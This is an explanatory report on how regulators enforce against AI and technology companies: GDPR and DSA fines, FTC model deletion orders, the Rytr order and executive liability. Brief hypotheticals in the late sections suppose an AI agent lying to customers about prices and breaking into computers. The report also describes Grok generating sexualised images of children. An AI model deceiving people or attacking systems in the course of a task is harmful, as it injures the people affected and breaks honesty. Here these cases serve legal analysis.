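Fines are also rare. Only 1.3 percent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to official figures that PPC Land cites. In 2025 Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases and imposed two fines, worth €47,000 together. The authority partly blames a procedure that makes companies submit original and duplicate documents on paper.

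If 1.3 percent were the true chance of a penalty, Becker's formula would require a fine 77 times the company's gain. The true chance is probably higher for a large company that commits a serious violation, because many complaints are minor or mistaken. But it could also be lower, because unnoticed violations don't lead to complaints.

### The annulment of Amazon's fine

Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over how it used personal data to target advertising, and ordered it to change its practices. Amazon lost its first appeal in March 2025 but won the second on 12 March 2026, when Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled the fine.

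The court agreed with the CNPD that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon had claimed a "legitimate interest" in processing the data, a legal ground that does not require users' consent, but the court held that this ground did not cover its advertising. The court also found that Amazon had not given users the information the GDPR requires (CNPD (2026)).

After the CNPD fined Amazon, the EU's highest court ruled that an authority can impose a GDPR fine only for an intentional or negligent violation. The CNPD had not examined whether Amazon was at fault, so the judges reviewing the fine overturned it. Their main criticism was that the CNPD had imposed it almost automatically, according to Luxtoday's *Court overturns record fine for Amazon* (2026). They sent the case back, so the CNPD can still fine Amazon if it carries out the missing analysis.

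Amazon had complied with the CNPD's order before the appeal hearing, so CNPD officials describe the case as a success. They have an interest in saying so, but they are largely right. Nearly five years after the decision, Amazon had changed its advertising practices and owed no fine. The threat of the fine may have encouraged Amazon to comply, but if Amazon expected to lose on the law, it had reason to change its practices anyway.

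### Italy's fine on OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned in April, when the Garante lifted the ban on condition that OpenAI make several changes and run an information campaign.

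After further investigation, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had told users too little about this, had no system for checking ages, and had not reported the March 2023 breach to the authority. It also found that OpenAI had never run the required campaign, and ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and websites.

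This was the only final GDPR enforcement decision in Europe about generative AI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

OpenAI appealed the Garante's €15 million fine on ten grounds. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI obtained a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante had no authority to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

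OpenAI had no base in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so it had no lead authority and every national authority could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's regulator formally recognised it on 15 February 2024, twenty days after Italy's Garante notified OpenAI of formal proceedings. The Garante sent Ireland the files on continuing violations but kept the files on violations it considered complete before that date.

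The judge rejected this distinction. Following an opinion from the board of European data protection authorities, she held that a case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has made a final decision. She reasoned that under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the violations before it could tell which authority should have investigated them. Other national authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

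The Court of Rome's ruling annulling the order of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law. Cross-Border Data Forum considered the Garante's main findings hard to contest. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm writes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that Ireland will presumably take over the allegations.

A developer under investigation in several EU countries can therefore move those cases to a single regulator by opening an office in that regulator's country. The Rome court did not find that OpenAI had done this deliberately, and technology companies have many other reasons to choose Ireland. The GDPR still lets a national authority take urgent temporary measures. The temporary ban led OpenAI to make commitments within weeks, while the fine brought in no money.

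### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet, and police forces pay to search them for a match. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed penalties totaling roughly €100 million and ordered the company to delete the data of people in their countries. By April 2025 Clearview had not paid anything, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia.

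Further penalties for noncompliance made no difference in Clearview AI's case. France fined the company €20 million in 2022 and gave it two months to comply, then added €5.2 million in 2023 (GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI*). In September 2024 the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million and threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued. Clearview called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. It never filed an objection, so it lost the right to appeal (Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*).

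Clearview may well be right that the fines are unenforceable. It appears to have no office, assets or legal representative in the EU, so authorities there have nothing to seize. American courts do not normally enforce another government's penalties, and no treaty requires them to. Delivering the decision can also be difficult. Greece sent its decision to its consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview collected it. Italy's regulator tried to notify the company through the FTC, hoping that an American judge might then order it to cooperate (Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*).

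Greek officials told Solomon that they had chosen the maximum fine for Clearview, €20 million, for its symbolic value and did not expect the company to pay. If Clearview never pays, the fine can at most deter its potential customers.

The Dutch authority therefore tried to put pressure on Clearview's potential users and its directors. It warned Dutch organisations that they could face penalties for using Clearview, a credible threat because Sweden had already fined its national police for doing so. It also announced that it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's directors personally. According to Tech Monitor, the authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that directors are liable if they know about a violation and can stop it but choose not to. The authority confirmed in 2025 that it was looking into this but released few details.

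Noyb, a campaign group, has since filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria. Executives could face prison if prosecutors brought charges and won, especially if they travelled to Europe, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. The complaint is only a request for prosecutors to act, not a criminal charge as the headline suggests.

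Clearview has contested only the UK's fine, of just over £7.5 million. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the UK's regulator lacked jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed this in October 2025. The Court of Appeal scheduled a three-day hearing starting on 19 October 2026. The main question is whether Clearview, or only its customers, monitors people's behaviour. According to a court filing by its opponent Privacy International, Clearview also argues that its work for foreign governments falls outside UK privacy law (described in Rijo (2026), *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The company appears to fear the deletion order more than the fine. It argues that deleting the data could end its business (Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

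Most leading AI developers have more to lose in Europe than Clearview does. A company with European offices and paying customers cannot easily ignore a regulator, but it can afford to appeal for years. A bank guarantee like OpenAI's may be one way to deal with such appeals, because the Italian government could have collected the €15 million immediately if OpenAI had lost.

### X and Grok

In December 2025 the European Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. The best-known violation involved the blue check marks on users' profiles. When X was called Twitter, they marked accounts whose owners the company had verified, but X sold them to subscribers. The Commission considered this deceptive and said it could expose users to scams.

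Like Amazon, X agreed to change its conduct while still contesting its fine. It asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Commission accepted the changes X had proposed to comply with the law.

In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in the EU court, and the European Commission replied that it had a solid case (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A Justice Department official accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies that are "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine*. Clearview makes a similar argument, although X openly offers its service to Europeans. The Commission now has to consider a possible dispute with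 the US government when it fines an American company, which could make large fines less likely.

The Commission is separately investigating X over its AI chatbot, Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. By one estimate, it produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. The Commission had not announced a fine over Grok by early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of those it already has.

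The Commission had not fined any model developer under the AI Act by then either.

### Whether the fines changed conduct

| Company and fine | Status of the fine | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, €746 million | Annulled; the regulator must reassess it | Complied with the order on advertising before the appeal hearing |
| OpenAI, €15 million | Annulled; Ireland may take up the case | Agreed to changes in 2023 to end a temporary ban |
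| Clearview, roughly €100 million in the EU | Unpaid | Apparently kept Europeans' data |
| X, €120 million | Under challenge in the EU's General Court | Proposed changes that the Commission accepted |

Three of the four companies agreed to change something, most likely because an authority had told them what to change. Amazon and X were also facing a fine at the time, so it is unclear whether an order alone would have been enough in their cases. OpenAI made its commitments more than a year before the Garante fined it, although it must have known that a fine was possible.

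These four cases are also unrepresentative. They became well known because the companies resisted. A company that quietly pays a fine and fixes the problem attracts much less attention, so the cases probably make fines look less effective than they are.

### What share prices can show

Economists often measure how much a fine hurts a company by looking at its share price. In an event study, they use earlier trading to predict how the shares would have moved on the day of the news, given what the whole market did. They attribute the rest of the movement to the news:

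*abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)*

Here *b* measures how strongly the shares usually follow the market, and *a* is their average return on a day when the market does not move.

On 12 July 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC had approved a $5 billion settlement with Facebook. The company's shares rose by about 1.8 percent that day, while the American market rose by about 0.5 percent. If Facebook's shares normally moved one for one with the market, the abnormal return was about 1.3 percent. That return was worth more than $7 billion to shareholders, which exceeded the fine.

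Facebook's share price already reflected most of the fine's cost by July, because the company had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. The rise in July probably reflected investors' relief that the case was ending without anything worse, such as limits on Facebook's advertising business. It therefore supports the view that investors considered the settlement mild, but it is little evidence of whether Facebook's managers became more careful with users' data.

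Facebook's shares had reacted much more strongly to the scandal itself, falling by about 18 percent in the eleven days after the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018, though technology shares were falling generally at the time. Facebook's shares had recovered by mid-May.

In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), Armour, Mayer and Polo studied penalties on British financial firms. Regulators normally kept these investigations secret until they announced the result, so earlier news was less likely to have already affected share prices. On average, the firms' market value fell by nearly nine times the amount of the fine, which the researchers attributed mainly to lost reputation. But share prices fell significantly only when a firm had wronged its own customers or investors, and not when the victims were outsiders.

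If the same is true of AI companies, a developer that misled its subscribers would lose much more than the fine. A developer whose model attacked a stranger's computers might lose little more than the fine, unless customers concluded that the product was unsafe for them too. Economists cannot test this on a company whose shares are not publicly traded.

### What research on corporate crime can show

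To learn whether penalties prevent violations, researchers have to measure violations. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a systematic review by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, combined studies that had tried to do this. It converted each study's result into an effect size, a common scale, so that it could average studies of, say, pollution and workplace safety.

On average, laws or punishments used alone had small and inconsistent effects. Companies broke the law less often when authorities combined several measures, such as inspections, advice and penalties. This is the most direct evidence available on whether fines deter companies, and it gives little support to relying on fines alone.

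The review cannot show that fines never work. Many of its studies compared punished companies with unpunished ones, but the punished companies may have been worse to begin with, and closer inspection may uncover more of their violations. Comparisons of companies with and without monitors have the same weaknesses. None of the review's studies covered developers of today's AI models.

### How often AI incidents lead to penalties

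*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened after 1,060 incidents in a public database of AI-related harm and controversy. It found punitive consequences in 114 cases (about 11 percent), and regulators or other government bodies imposed them in 101 of these. Victims or others received compensation in 65 cases (about 6 percent). The most common response, in 51 percent of cases, was a public statement from whoever had caused the harm.

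Xiao and colleagues counted bans, prosecutions and dismissals as well as fines, and some of the people punished were users, so the 11 percent is not the share of AI companies that authorities fined. One of these users was a Massachusetts man whom police arrested for cyberstalking after he made fake nude images with AI tools. Not everyone in the database had broken the law.

The researchers used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to classify the incidents. It identified the type of response correctly 87 percent of the time in a sample that people also checked, so the count of a fairly rare outcome such as punishment could be noticeably wrong. The database relies mainly on news reports, which cover prominent cases more often and miss private settlements. Some incidents were also recent, and investigations or lawsuits over them may have ended in penalties after the researchers stopped collecting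 data in December 2024.

A count of what followed each incident also cannot show whether penalties prevented later incidents, because it does not compare penalized companies with similar companies that were not penalized.

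## US federal orders against AI companies and orders to delete models

A model deletion order requires a company to destroy any AI model or algorithm it built from unlawfully obtained data, whereas a company that only pays a fine can usually keep what it built by breaking the law. The FTC has obtained such orders against a photo app, a weight-loss service for children and a pharmacy chain, none of which was developing a leading general-purpose model.

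Ordering a company to delete a model is similar to disgorgement, except that the company gives up a product instead of money. If the FTC made a company delete only the data, the company would still have the model trained on it. The FTC used to accept this. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* contrasts the first of the three orders with an earlier settlement over children's data, which let Google and YouTube keep the technology they had developed. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the change a "course correction".

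### Everalbum

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. The feature was on by default, and until April 2019 users outside Illinois, Texas, Washington State and the European Union could not turn it off. Everalbum had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. It combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets, and used the results to develop face recognition services that it sold to businesses.

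Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had ninety days to destroy any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of its Ever app. The words "in part" mattered because Everalbum had combined images of its users' faces with public ones. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

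Everalbum stayed in business after the order. It had already closed the Ever app in 2020, and it renamed itself Paravision in 2021. After comments from a privacy group, the FTC agreed to publish the company's compliance report with redactions, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. In that 2022 report, Paravision addressed the deletion in one sentence, saying it had sent the FTC the required statements on time. The company was still selling face recognition, which it said it had trained only on public datasets, photos of consenting employees, and images bought from foreign suppliers who had to obtain consent.

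### Kurbo and Rite Aid

Kurbo, a subsidiary of the company formerly called Weight Watchers, offered an app that tracked the food, activity and weight of children as young as eight. The government alleged that the app's sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13 to join without a parent. According to the FTC, hundreds later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13, and Kurbo let them keep using the app.

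In 2022 Kurbo and its parent agreed to delete the data they had collected illegally, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay a $1.5 million penalty. A federal court approved the settlement as a consent decree. The law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) shows that the definition of what they had to destroy closely followed Everalbum's. The penalty was possible because the case fell under the children's privacy law.

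The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more common in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. Employees who trusted the alerts followed customers, searched them or called the police. According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and discouraged employees from telling customers about it.

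A federal court entered the Rite Aid settlement in February 2024. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and any algorithms developed from them and tell outside companies holding them to do the same. It also accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. Its chief executive must certify compliance every year.

### Destroying a model or banning its use

In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) treats destroying a model and banning its use as separate legal instruments. Everalbum had to destroy its models but could train new ones on lawful data, whereas Rite Aid could not use face recognition in its shops even if it bought an accurate, lawfully trained system.

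Model deletion orders and bans on use suit different kinds of harm. Everalbum allegedly obtained its training data improperly, so deleting the resulting models removed its gain. Rite Aid harmed customers through the way it used its system, and a system trained on properly obtained data could have humiliated them just as easily. Bans can also be easier to check, because shop employees and customers may notice a system in use. But unless the model is also deleted, someone could steal it, sell it or start using it again when the ban ends.

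The reasoning behind the Everalbum order would not justify deleting a dangerous model trained entirely on data the developer had the right to use, because the developer would have no unlawful gain to give up. An authority would need a different legal ground, such as the danger itself, and might find it easier to get a ban on particular uses.

### One tainted dataset in a large model

Suppose Marlow, the fictional chatbot company, spent $200 million training its next model on 10 trillion words, and 100 million of those words, or 0.001 percent, came from children's conversations it had promised to delete. The order against Everalbum set no minimum share of training data, so under the same wording Marlow would have to destroy the whole model.

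There is a good argument for such a strict rule. No one can reliably remove the influence of particular data from a finished model, although researchers are working on methods for this, known as machine unlearning. A minimum share would also encourage companies to add lawful data until the unlawful share fell below it. On the other hand, 0.001 percent of a $200 million training cost is $2,000, and a judge might find it hard to justify destroying the whole model over that amount. Deletion would also harm customers who depended on the model, much as Wells Fargo's growth cap threatened to hurt small businesses during the pandemic.

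A company may sometimes be able to avoid retraining from scratch, because developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. If Marlow added the conversations only in the last tenth of training, it could go back to a copy saved before then and repeat the rest without them. The wording of the Everalbum order would allow this, because Marlow would not have used the conversations to develop the earlier copy. If costs were spread evenly over the training, repeating the last tenth would cost about $20 million.

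Marlow would probably fight an order to delete the whole model. Everalbum, Kurbo and Rite Aid all settled, so no court decided in those cases whether the FTC could order deletion without the company's consent. Marlow could argue that deletion undoes a past gain, which the FTC cannot do through a section 13(b) injunction under the Supreme Court's *AMG* ruling. The FTC could reply that deletion prevents Marlow from using the model in future, or it could avoid section 13(b) by issuing an administrative order.

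### Copies, successors and released weights

A developer ordered to delete one model may have built others from it. If Marlow adapted its model trained on children's data into a homework tutor, the tutor would retain much of what the original had learned, and Marlow would have developed it at least "in part" with that data. It is less clear whether the order would cover a new model trained only on the old one's answers. Rite Aid's order applies to models "derived" from the photos, which is perhaps a little broader. An authority would do better to list these cases in its order, to avoid the vagueness of the FTC's order against LabMD.

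A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are easy to copy. If Marlow had published them, it could delete its own copy and remove the download link, but thousands of strangers might still have copies. A court order binds the company, its staff and people who knowingly act with it. It would not normally bind someone who had already downloaded the weights. Rite Aid's duty to tell others to delete their copies is more useful with a few known suppliers than with anonymous users.

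Perez describes how courts have also dealt with scattered digital copies by acting against the few companies that control access to them. In *Google Spain*, the EU's highest court required Google to remove some links from searches for a person's name, even though the newspaper pages stayed online. An authority could similarly ask the main platforms that host AI models to stop offering a particular model, but it would need legal power over those platforms, and people could still share the model privately.

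### Verifying deletion

Perez points out that an outsider cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted a model, because the company can copy the weights quickly and may change a descendant model beyond recognition. The Everalbum and Rite Aid orders therefore rely on the companies' sworn statements.

The FTC has other ways to check compliance. Everalbum's order lets the agency demand records within ten days, interview employees who agree to it and pose as a customer. At a large developer, inspectors could compare training records with the list of deleted models, search cloud storage accounts and test whether a surviving model reproduces the forbidden data. None of this can prove that no copy exists, and the best source may be an employee who knows about a hidden one.

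Everalbum's order also lets the company keep a model if another law or a court order requires it, including the rules on preserving evidence for lawsuits. This exception could be far more important for a leading AI developer, which might have to store a model for years if it faced many lawsuits over it. Everalbum had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and then confirm the deletion within thirty days after the legal duty to keep it ended. An order against a larger company could also specify who holds the stored copy and forbid anyone to run it.

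### Cases about AI marketing

Most of the FTC's other AI cases are about advertising. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, the agency announced five cases together in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply, and its staff noted that three involved deceptive business opportunities, a familiar kind of fraud. Another was against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

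The FTC kept bringing such cases under the next administration. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes several. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as accurate for ordinary users, but the FTC alleged that its model had been trained mainly to classify academic writing. Air AI allegedly misled small businesses about how much they could earn with its conversational AI and whether they could get refunds. The settlement included an $18 million judgment, of which Air AI and its owners have to pay only $50,000.

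Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold a service called Active Listening, which they said could target advertisements using conversations picked up by people's smart devices. The FTC said the service did not listen to anyone and that the firms were reselling, at a large markup, email lists bought from data brokers. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each.

In each of these cases the FTC only had to compare a company's claims with its product. It did not have to explain why a model behaved as it did, or decide who was responsible for something the model did on its own. Such cases are therefore much easier to win, but they provide little guidance on a model that works as advertised and still causes harm. The companies were also small for the AI industry. Air AI's payment suggests that even an $18 million judgment does little to deter a company that cannot pay it,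 although Air AI and its operators also accepted a ban on selling business opportunities.

### The Rytr order

The remaining case from September 2024 was against Rytr, which sold a writing service with more than 40 AI tools for emails, song lyrics, job descriptions and other texts. One tool wrote product reviews from a few keywords, and subscribers paying $29 a month could generate as many as they liked. The FTC alleged that the reviews contained specific details the user had never supplied, so anyone who posted them would almost certainly deceive readers. Some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews.

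The FTC's case against Rytr relied on an old rule that a company is responsible for deception if it gives others the means to deceive the public. The FTC did not accuse Rytr itself of saying anything false. It also argued separately that the tool was unfair. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC finalized an order banning the company from offering any service for generating reviews.

Two of the five commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, traced the rule to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing maker that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The retailers knew the labels were false but their customers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible. He argued that the rule normally covers products that are deceptive in themselves or have no honest use, and misleading sales material that others pass on. When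 a product has both honest and dishonest uses, he argued, the FTC must show that the seller knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law. Without this requirement, he wrote, the FTC could act against makers of pencils and printers.

The other dissent, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024), objected to using settlements to obtain orders that a court would probably refuse to grant. Her objection could also apply to the model deletion orders that the FTC obtained against Everalbum, Kurbo and Rite Aid without a trial.

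The dissenters had a strong point about the evidence, because the complaint did not identify a single false review that anyone had published with Rytr's help. Ferguson's comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil does not invent details about a product its owner may never have used. A subscriber who generates thousands of reviews is unlikely to be describing personal experiences, so the FTC might have been able to show that Rytr had reason to suspect fraud, but its complaint did not make that connection.

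### Why the FTC withdrew the order

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to review investigations begun under the previous administration. On 22 December 2025 the FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, set aside the Rytr order by two votes to none, with Rytr's consent.

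The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gave two main reasons. First, the facts alleged did not amount to a violation, because the complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing material, sold an inherently deceptive product or known that its customers would deceive anyone. The complaint also failed to show a likely injury to consumers or to weigh the tool's benefits. Second, an order not based on a violation could not protect consumers and so burdened innovation needlessly.

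The second reason depends almost entirely on the first. Rytr had to give up only one of its many tools, which it had apparently stopped offering by the time of the 2024 complaint, so the order itself can hardly have held back AI. The commissioners were more worried about the precedent, because if the FTC could treat one general-purpose tool as illegal for what users might do with it, it could do the same to many others.

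A new FTC majority took a different view of the same complaint, and did not say that the facts had changed since 2024. The law allows the FTC to cancel an order whenever it decides that the public interest requires it. The FTC could in principle cancel Everalbum's consent order in the same way, but not Kurbo's and Rite Aid's consent decrees. X also appealed to AI innovation in its 2026 petition to end Twitter's privacy order.

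### Federal policy on state AI laws

The FTC has also proposed using its ban on deception against some state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order required the agency to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC published a proposed policy statement in July 2026 and took comments until the end of that month.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's proposal assumes that AI companies have led users to expect truthful answers that serve the users' own goals. A company could therefore be deceiving its users if it secretly trains a model to pursue another goal, such as an ideological one. Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology would not count as deception, although a company could still break the law by understating how often they happen. A company could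 protect itself by disclosing the other goal, but disclosure in the small print would not be enough.

The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which it says could make developers liable when their customers' use of a model has discriminatory results. The FTC fears that developers would quietly alter their models' answers to avoid liability. It argues that developers who did this could not use obeying state law as a defense, and it considers the state law "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal law.

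This argument is weaker if a developer can avoid deception by telling users what it has changed, because the developer can then usually obey both laws. Arnold & Porter expects states to argue this, and expects the FTC to reply that some changes are too difficult to disclose fully. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the agency cannot override state laws Congress has left in place. A policy statement does not bind judges, so a court would have to decide whether the FTC is right.

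The theory would help a developer less if a state sued it for making false claims about safety, because federal law also forbids that deception. The states' lawsuits over harm to chatbot users may test how far their ordinary consumer protection laws reach.

### AI agents and harm without a false claim

The FTC's reasoning in Rytr assumes that a person decides to deceive someone and uses a tool to do it. But an AI agent can make false statements without anyone intending it to. If Marlow used an agent to sell subscriptions and the agent misled parents about the price, Marlow would probably be responsible under the ordinary rules. The agent would be speaking for the company, and the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive its customers.

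Marlow's liability is less clear if it licensed the agent to a shop and the agent lied to the shop's customers. The shop would have made the false statements through the agent, and Marlow would have supplied the means. Under the test the FTC applied to Rytr, the agency would have to show that Marlow knew or had reason to know that the agent would lie. Marlow's own safety tests could be the best evidence of this, which might give developers a reason to test less.

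A break-in by an AI agent would be even harder to fit into the FTC's existing cases. If the developer had trained the model lawfully and made no false claims about it, neither the Everalbum order nor the marketing cases would give the FTC a basis to act. The FTC could argue that releasing or running the agent without adequate safeguards was an unfair practice. The break-in might provide the evidence of injury that the Rytr complaint lacked, but the FTC would still have to show that the injury fell on consumers and outweighed the benefits of the developer's conduct.

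## Civil and regulatory liability of executives

Some FTC settlements, such as Air AI's, bind both the company and the people who ran it. The argument for penalising executives personally has three premises: shareholders bear the cost of a company's fines, executives make the decisions that lead to them, and people take more care when they could lose something of their own. If all three are true, executives should bear part of the loss.

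The first premise depends on how much of the company an executive owns. Suppose the chief executive of Marlow, the fictional chatbot company, owns 0.2 percent of its shares and will receive a $2 million bonus for releasing a model on time. If the release leads to a $50 million fine, the chief executive's shares lose only about $100,000. Founders can lose much more. Mark Zuckerberg owned roughly 13 percent of Facebook in 2019, so his share of its $5 billion penalty was about $650 million.

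The second premise is hard to apply in a large company, where hundreds of people may contribute to a decision and the chief executive may never hear of it. Much of the law on executive liability is about which of these people to hold responsible.

Little direct evidence supports the third premise, though people who advise boards tend to believe it. One regulatory specialist told Global Relay, a compliance technology firm, that directors lose interest when they hear about fines on companies but listen when they could be fined or disqualified themselves. Even if that is right, a personal penalty deters executives only if they expect to bear it themselves.

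### What the FTC must prove about an executive

The FTC must first show that the company broke the law. To get an order governing an executive's future conduct, it must then show that the executive took part in the violation or had authority to control the company, according to the *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in a case against Doxo, a bill-payment website.

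To make the executive repay customers, the FTC must also prove knowledge, by showing that the executive knew about the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or strongly suspected fraud and deliberately avoided finding out. Marlow's chief executive would probably meet the control test. But if nobody had told the chief executive that engineers were keeping children's conversations, the FTC could obtain an order but no money. An unanswered email warning about the practice might be enough to prove knowledge.

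The Doxo case shows how hard the test can be to meet. The FTC sued the company and two of its founders in 2024, alleging that its search advertisements made it look like the official place to pay other companies' bills. In May 2026 Judge Thomas Zilly ruled that Doxo had broken a law on online subscriptions. It had taken customers' card details before telling them the terms of a $5.99 monthly plan, and had falsely told them that subscribers paid no delivery fees on any bill.

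Zilly did not rule against the founders, Steve Shivers and Roger Parks. He found that their control and knowledge were still in dispute and left those questions for trial. Shivers was the chief executive and largest individual shareholder. Doxo had received 141 communications from government agencies since 2016, most of them passing on complaints, and Parks had sent Shivers a message about how many pages subscribers had to click through to find the plan's terms. Shivers replied that he had not known Doxo was misleading anyone.

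The case has not gone to trial because the parties announced a $2.1 million settlement in August 2026, subject to court approval, according to Orrick's *FTC announces proposed $2.1M settlement over allegedly misleading bill-payment advertisements and fees* (2026). The money is for customers. The settlement also restricts how Shivers and Parks themselves advertise bill-payment services, describe fees and obtain consent for charges, according to GRC Report. Payments Dive reported that Doxo did not admit or deny the allegations.

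The FTC may collect little of a large judgment it wins against an individual. In June and July 2026 it obtained orders against former officers of Celsius, a bankrupt cryptocurrency lender, and each order included a judgment of $4.72 billion. Orrick (2026) reports that the FTC suspended those judgments. Together, the officers' payments come to a little over $16 million, well under 1 percent of $4.72 billion.

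### An order that follows the executive

In January 2023 the FTC issued a consent order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery app, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. The agency alleged that both had known about security problems for two years before a hacker took data on about 2.5 million customers. Rellas paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but part of the order applies to him even if he leaves Drizly.

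Until January 2033, Rellas must set up a security programme within 180 days at any other business that holds information on at least 25,000 consumers. This applies if he is the business's majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for information security. The business must check for vulnerabilities every four months and test every year whether outsiders could break in. Rellas must also tell the FTC within 14 days if his job changes. The FTC explained that executives often move between companies despite a poor record.

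Uber bought Drizly in 2021 and closed the app in 2024, after which an order against the company alone would have achieved little. The terms that bind Rellas personally are weaker than Drizly's in that they do not require his later companies to hire an outside assessor every two years.

All four commissioners voted for the order, but Christine Wilson dissented from naming Rellas. She argued that most chief executives of large companies have little or no involvement in the practices the FTC investigates, CyberScoop reported. She also thought companies were better placed than regulators to decide which risks need a chief executive's regular attention, according to the National Law Review. Her argument is stronger for a company with 50,000 employees than for Drizly. Rellas had hired senior executives for other areas but nobody to run security, according to the FTC's complaint.

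### Penalties on Wells Fargo's executives

Bank regulators have more power over individuals than the FTC does. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, can fine a bank's executives and ban them from the industry. In January 2020 it settled with John Stumpf, Wells Fargo's chief executive until the fake-accounts scandal, who accepted a ban and a $17.5 million penalty (OCC (2020)). On the same day it charged five other executives.

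| Executive | Settled | Final penalty | Industry ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf, chief executive | January 2020 | $17.5 million | Yes |
| Hope Hardison, head of human resources | January 2020 | $2.25 million | No |
| Michael Loughlin, chief risk officer | January 2020 | $1.25 million | No |
| Carrie Tolstedt, head of retail banking | March 2023 | $17 million | Yes |
| David Julian and Paul McLinko, auditors | April 2025 | $150,000 together | No |
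| Claudia Russ Anderson, retail risk officer | October 2025 | $0 | No |

The OCC collected more than $43 million from Wells Fargo's former executives, about four-fifths of it from Stumpf and Tolstedt. Tolstedt, whose settlement the OCC (2023) announced, had run the division where employees opened the accounts. The bank itself took back $69 million in pay from Stumpf and $67 million from Tolstedt, about four times the penalty each paid, according to American Banker's *OCC drops hammer on Stumpf, seven other ex-Wells Fargo execs*.

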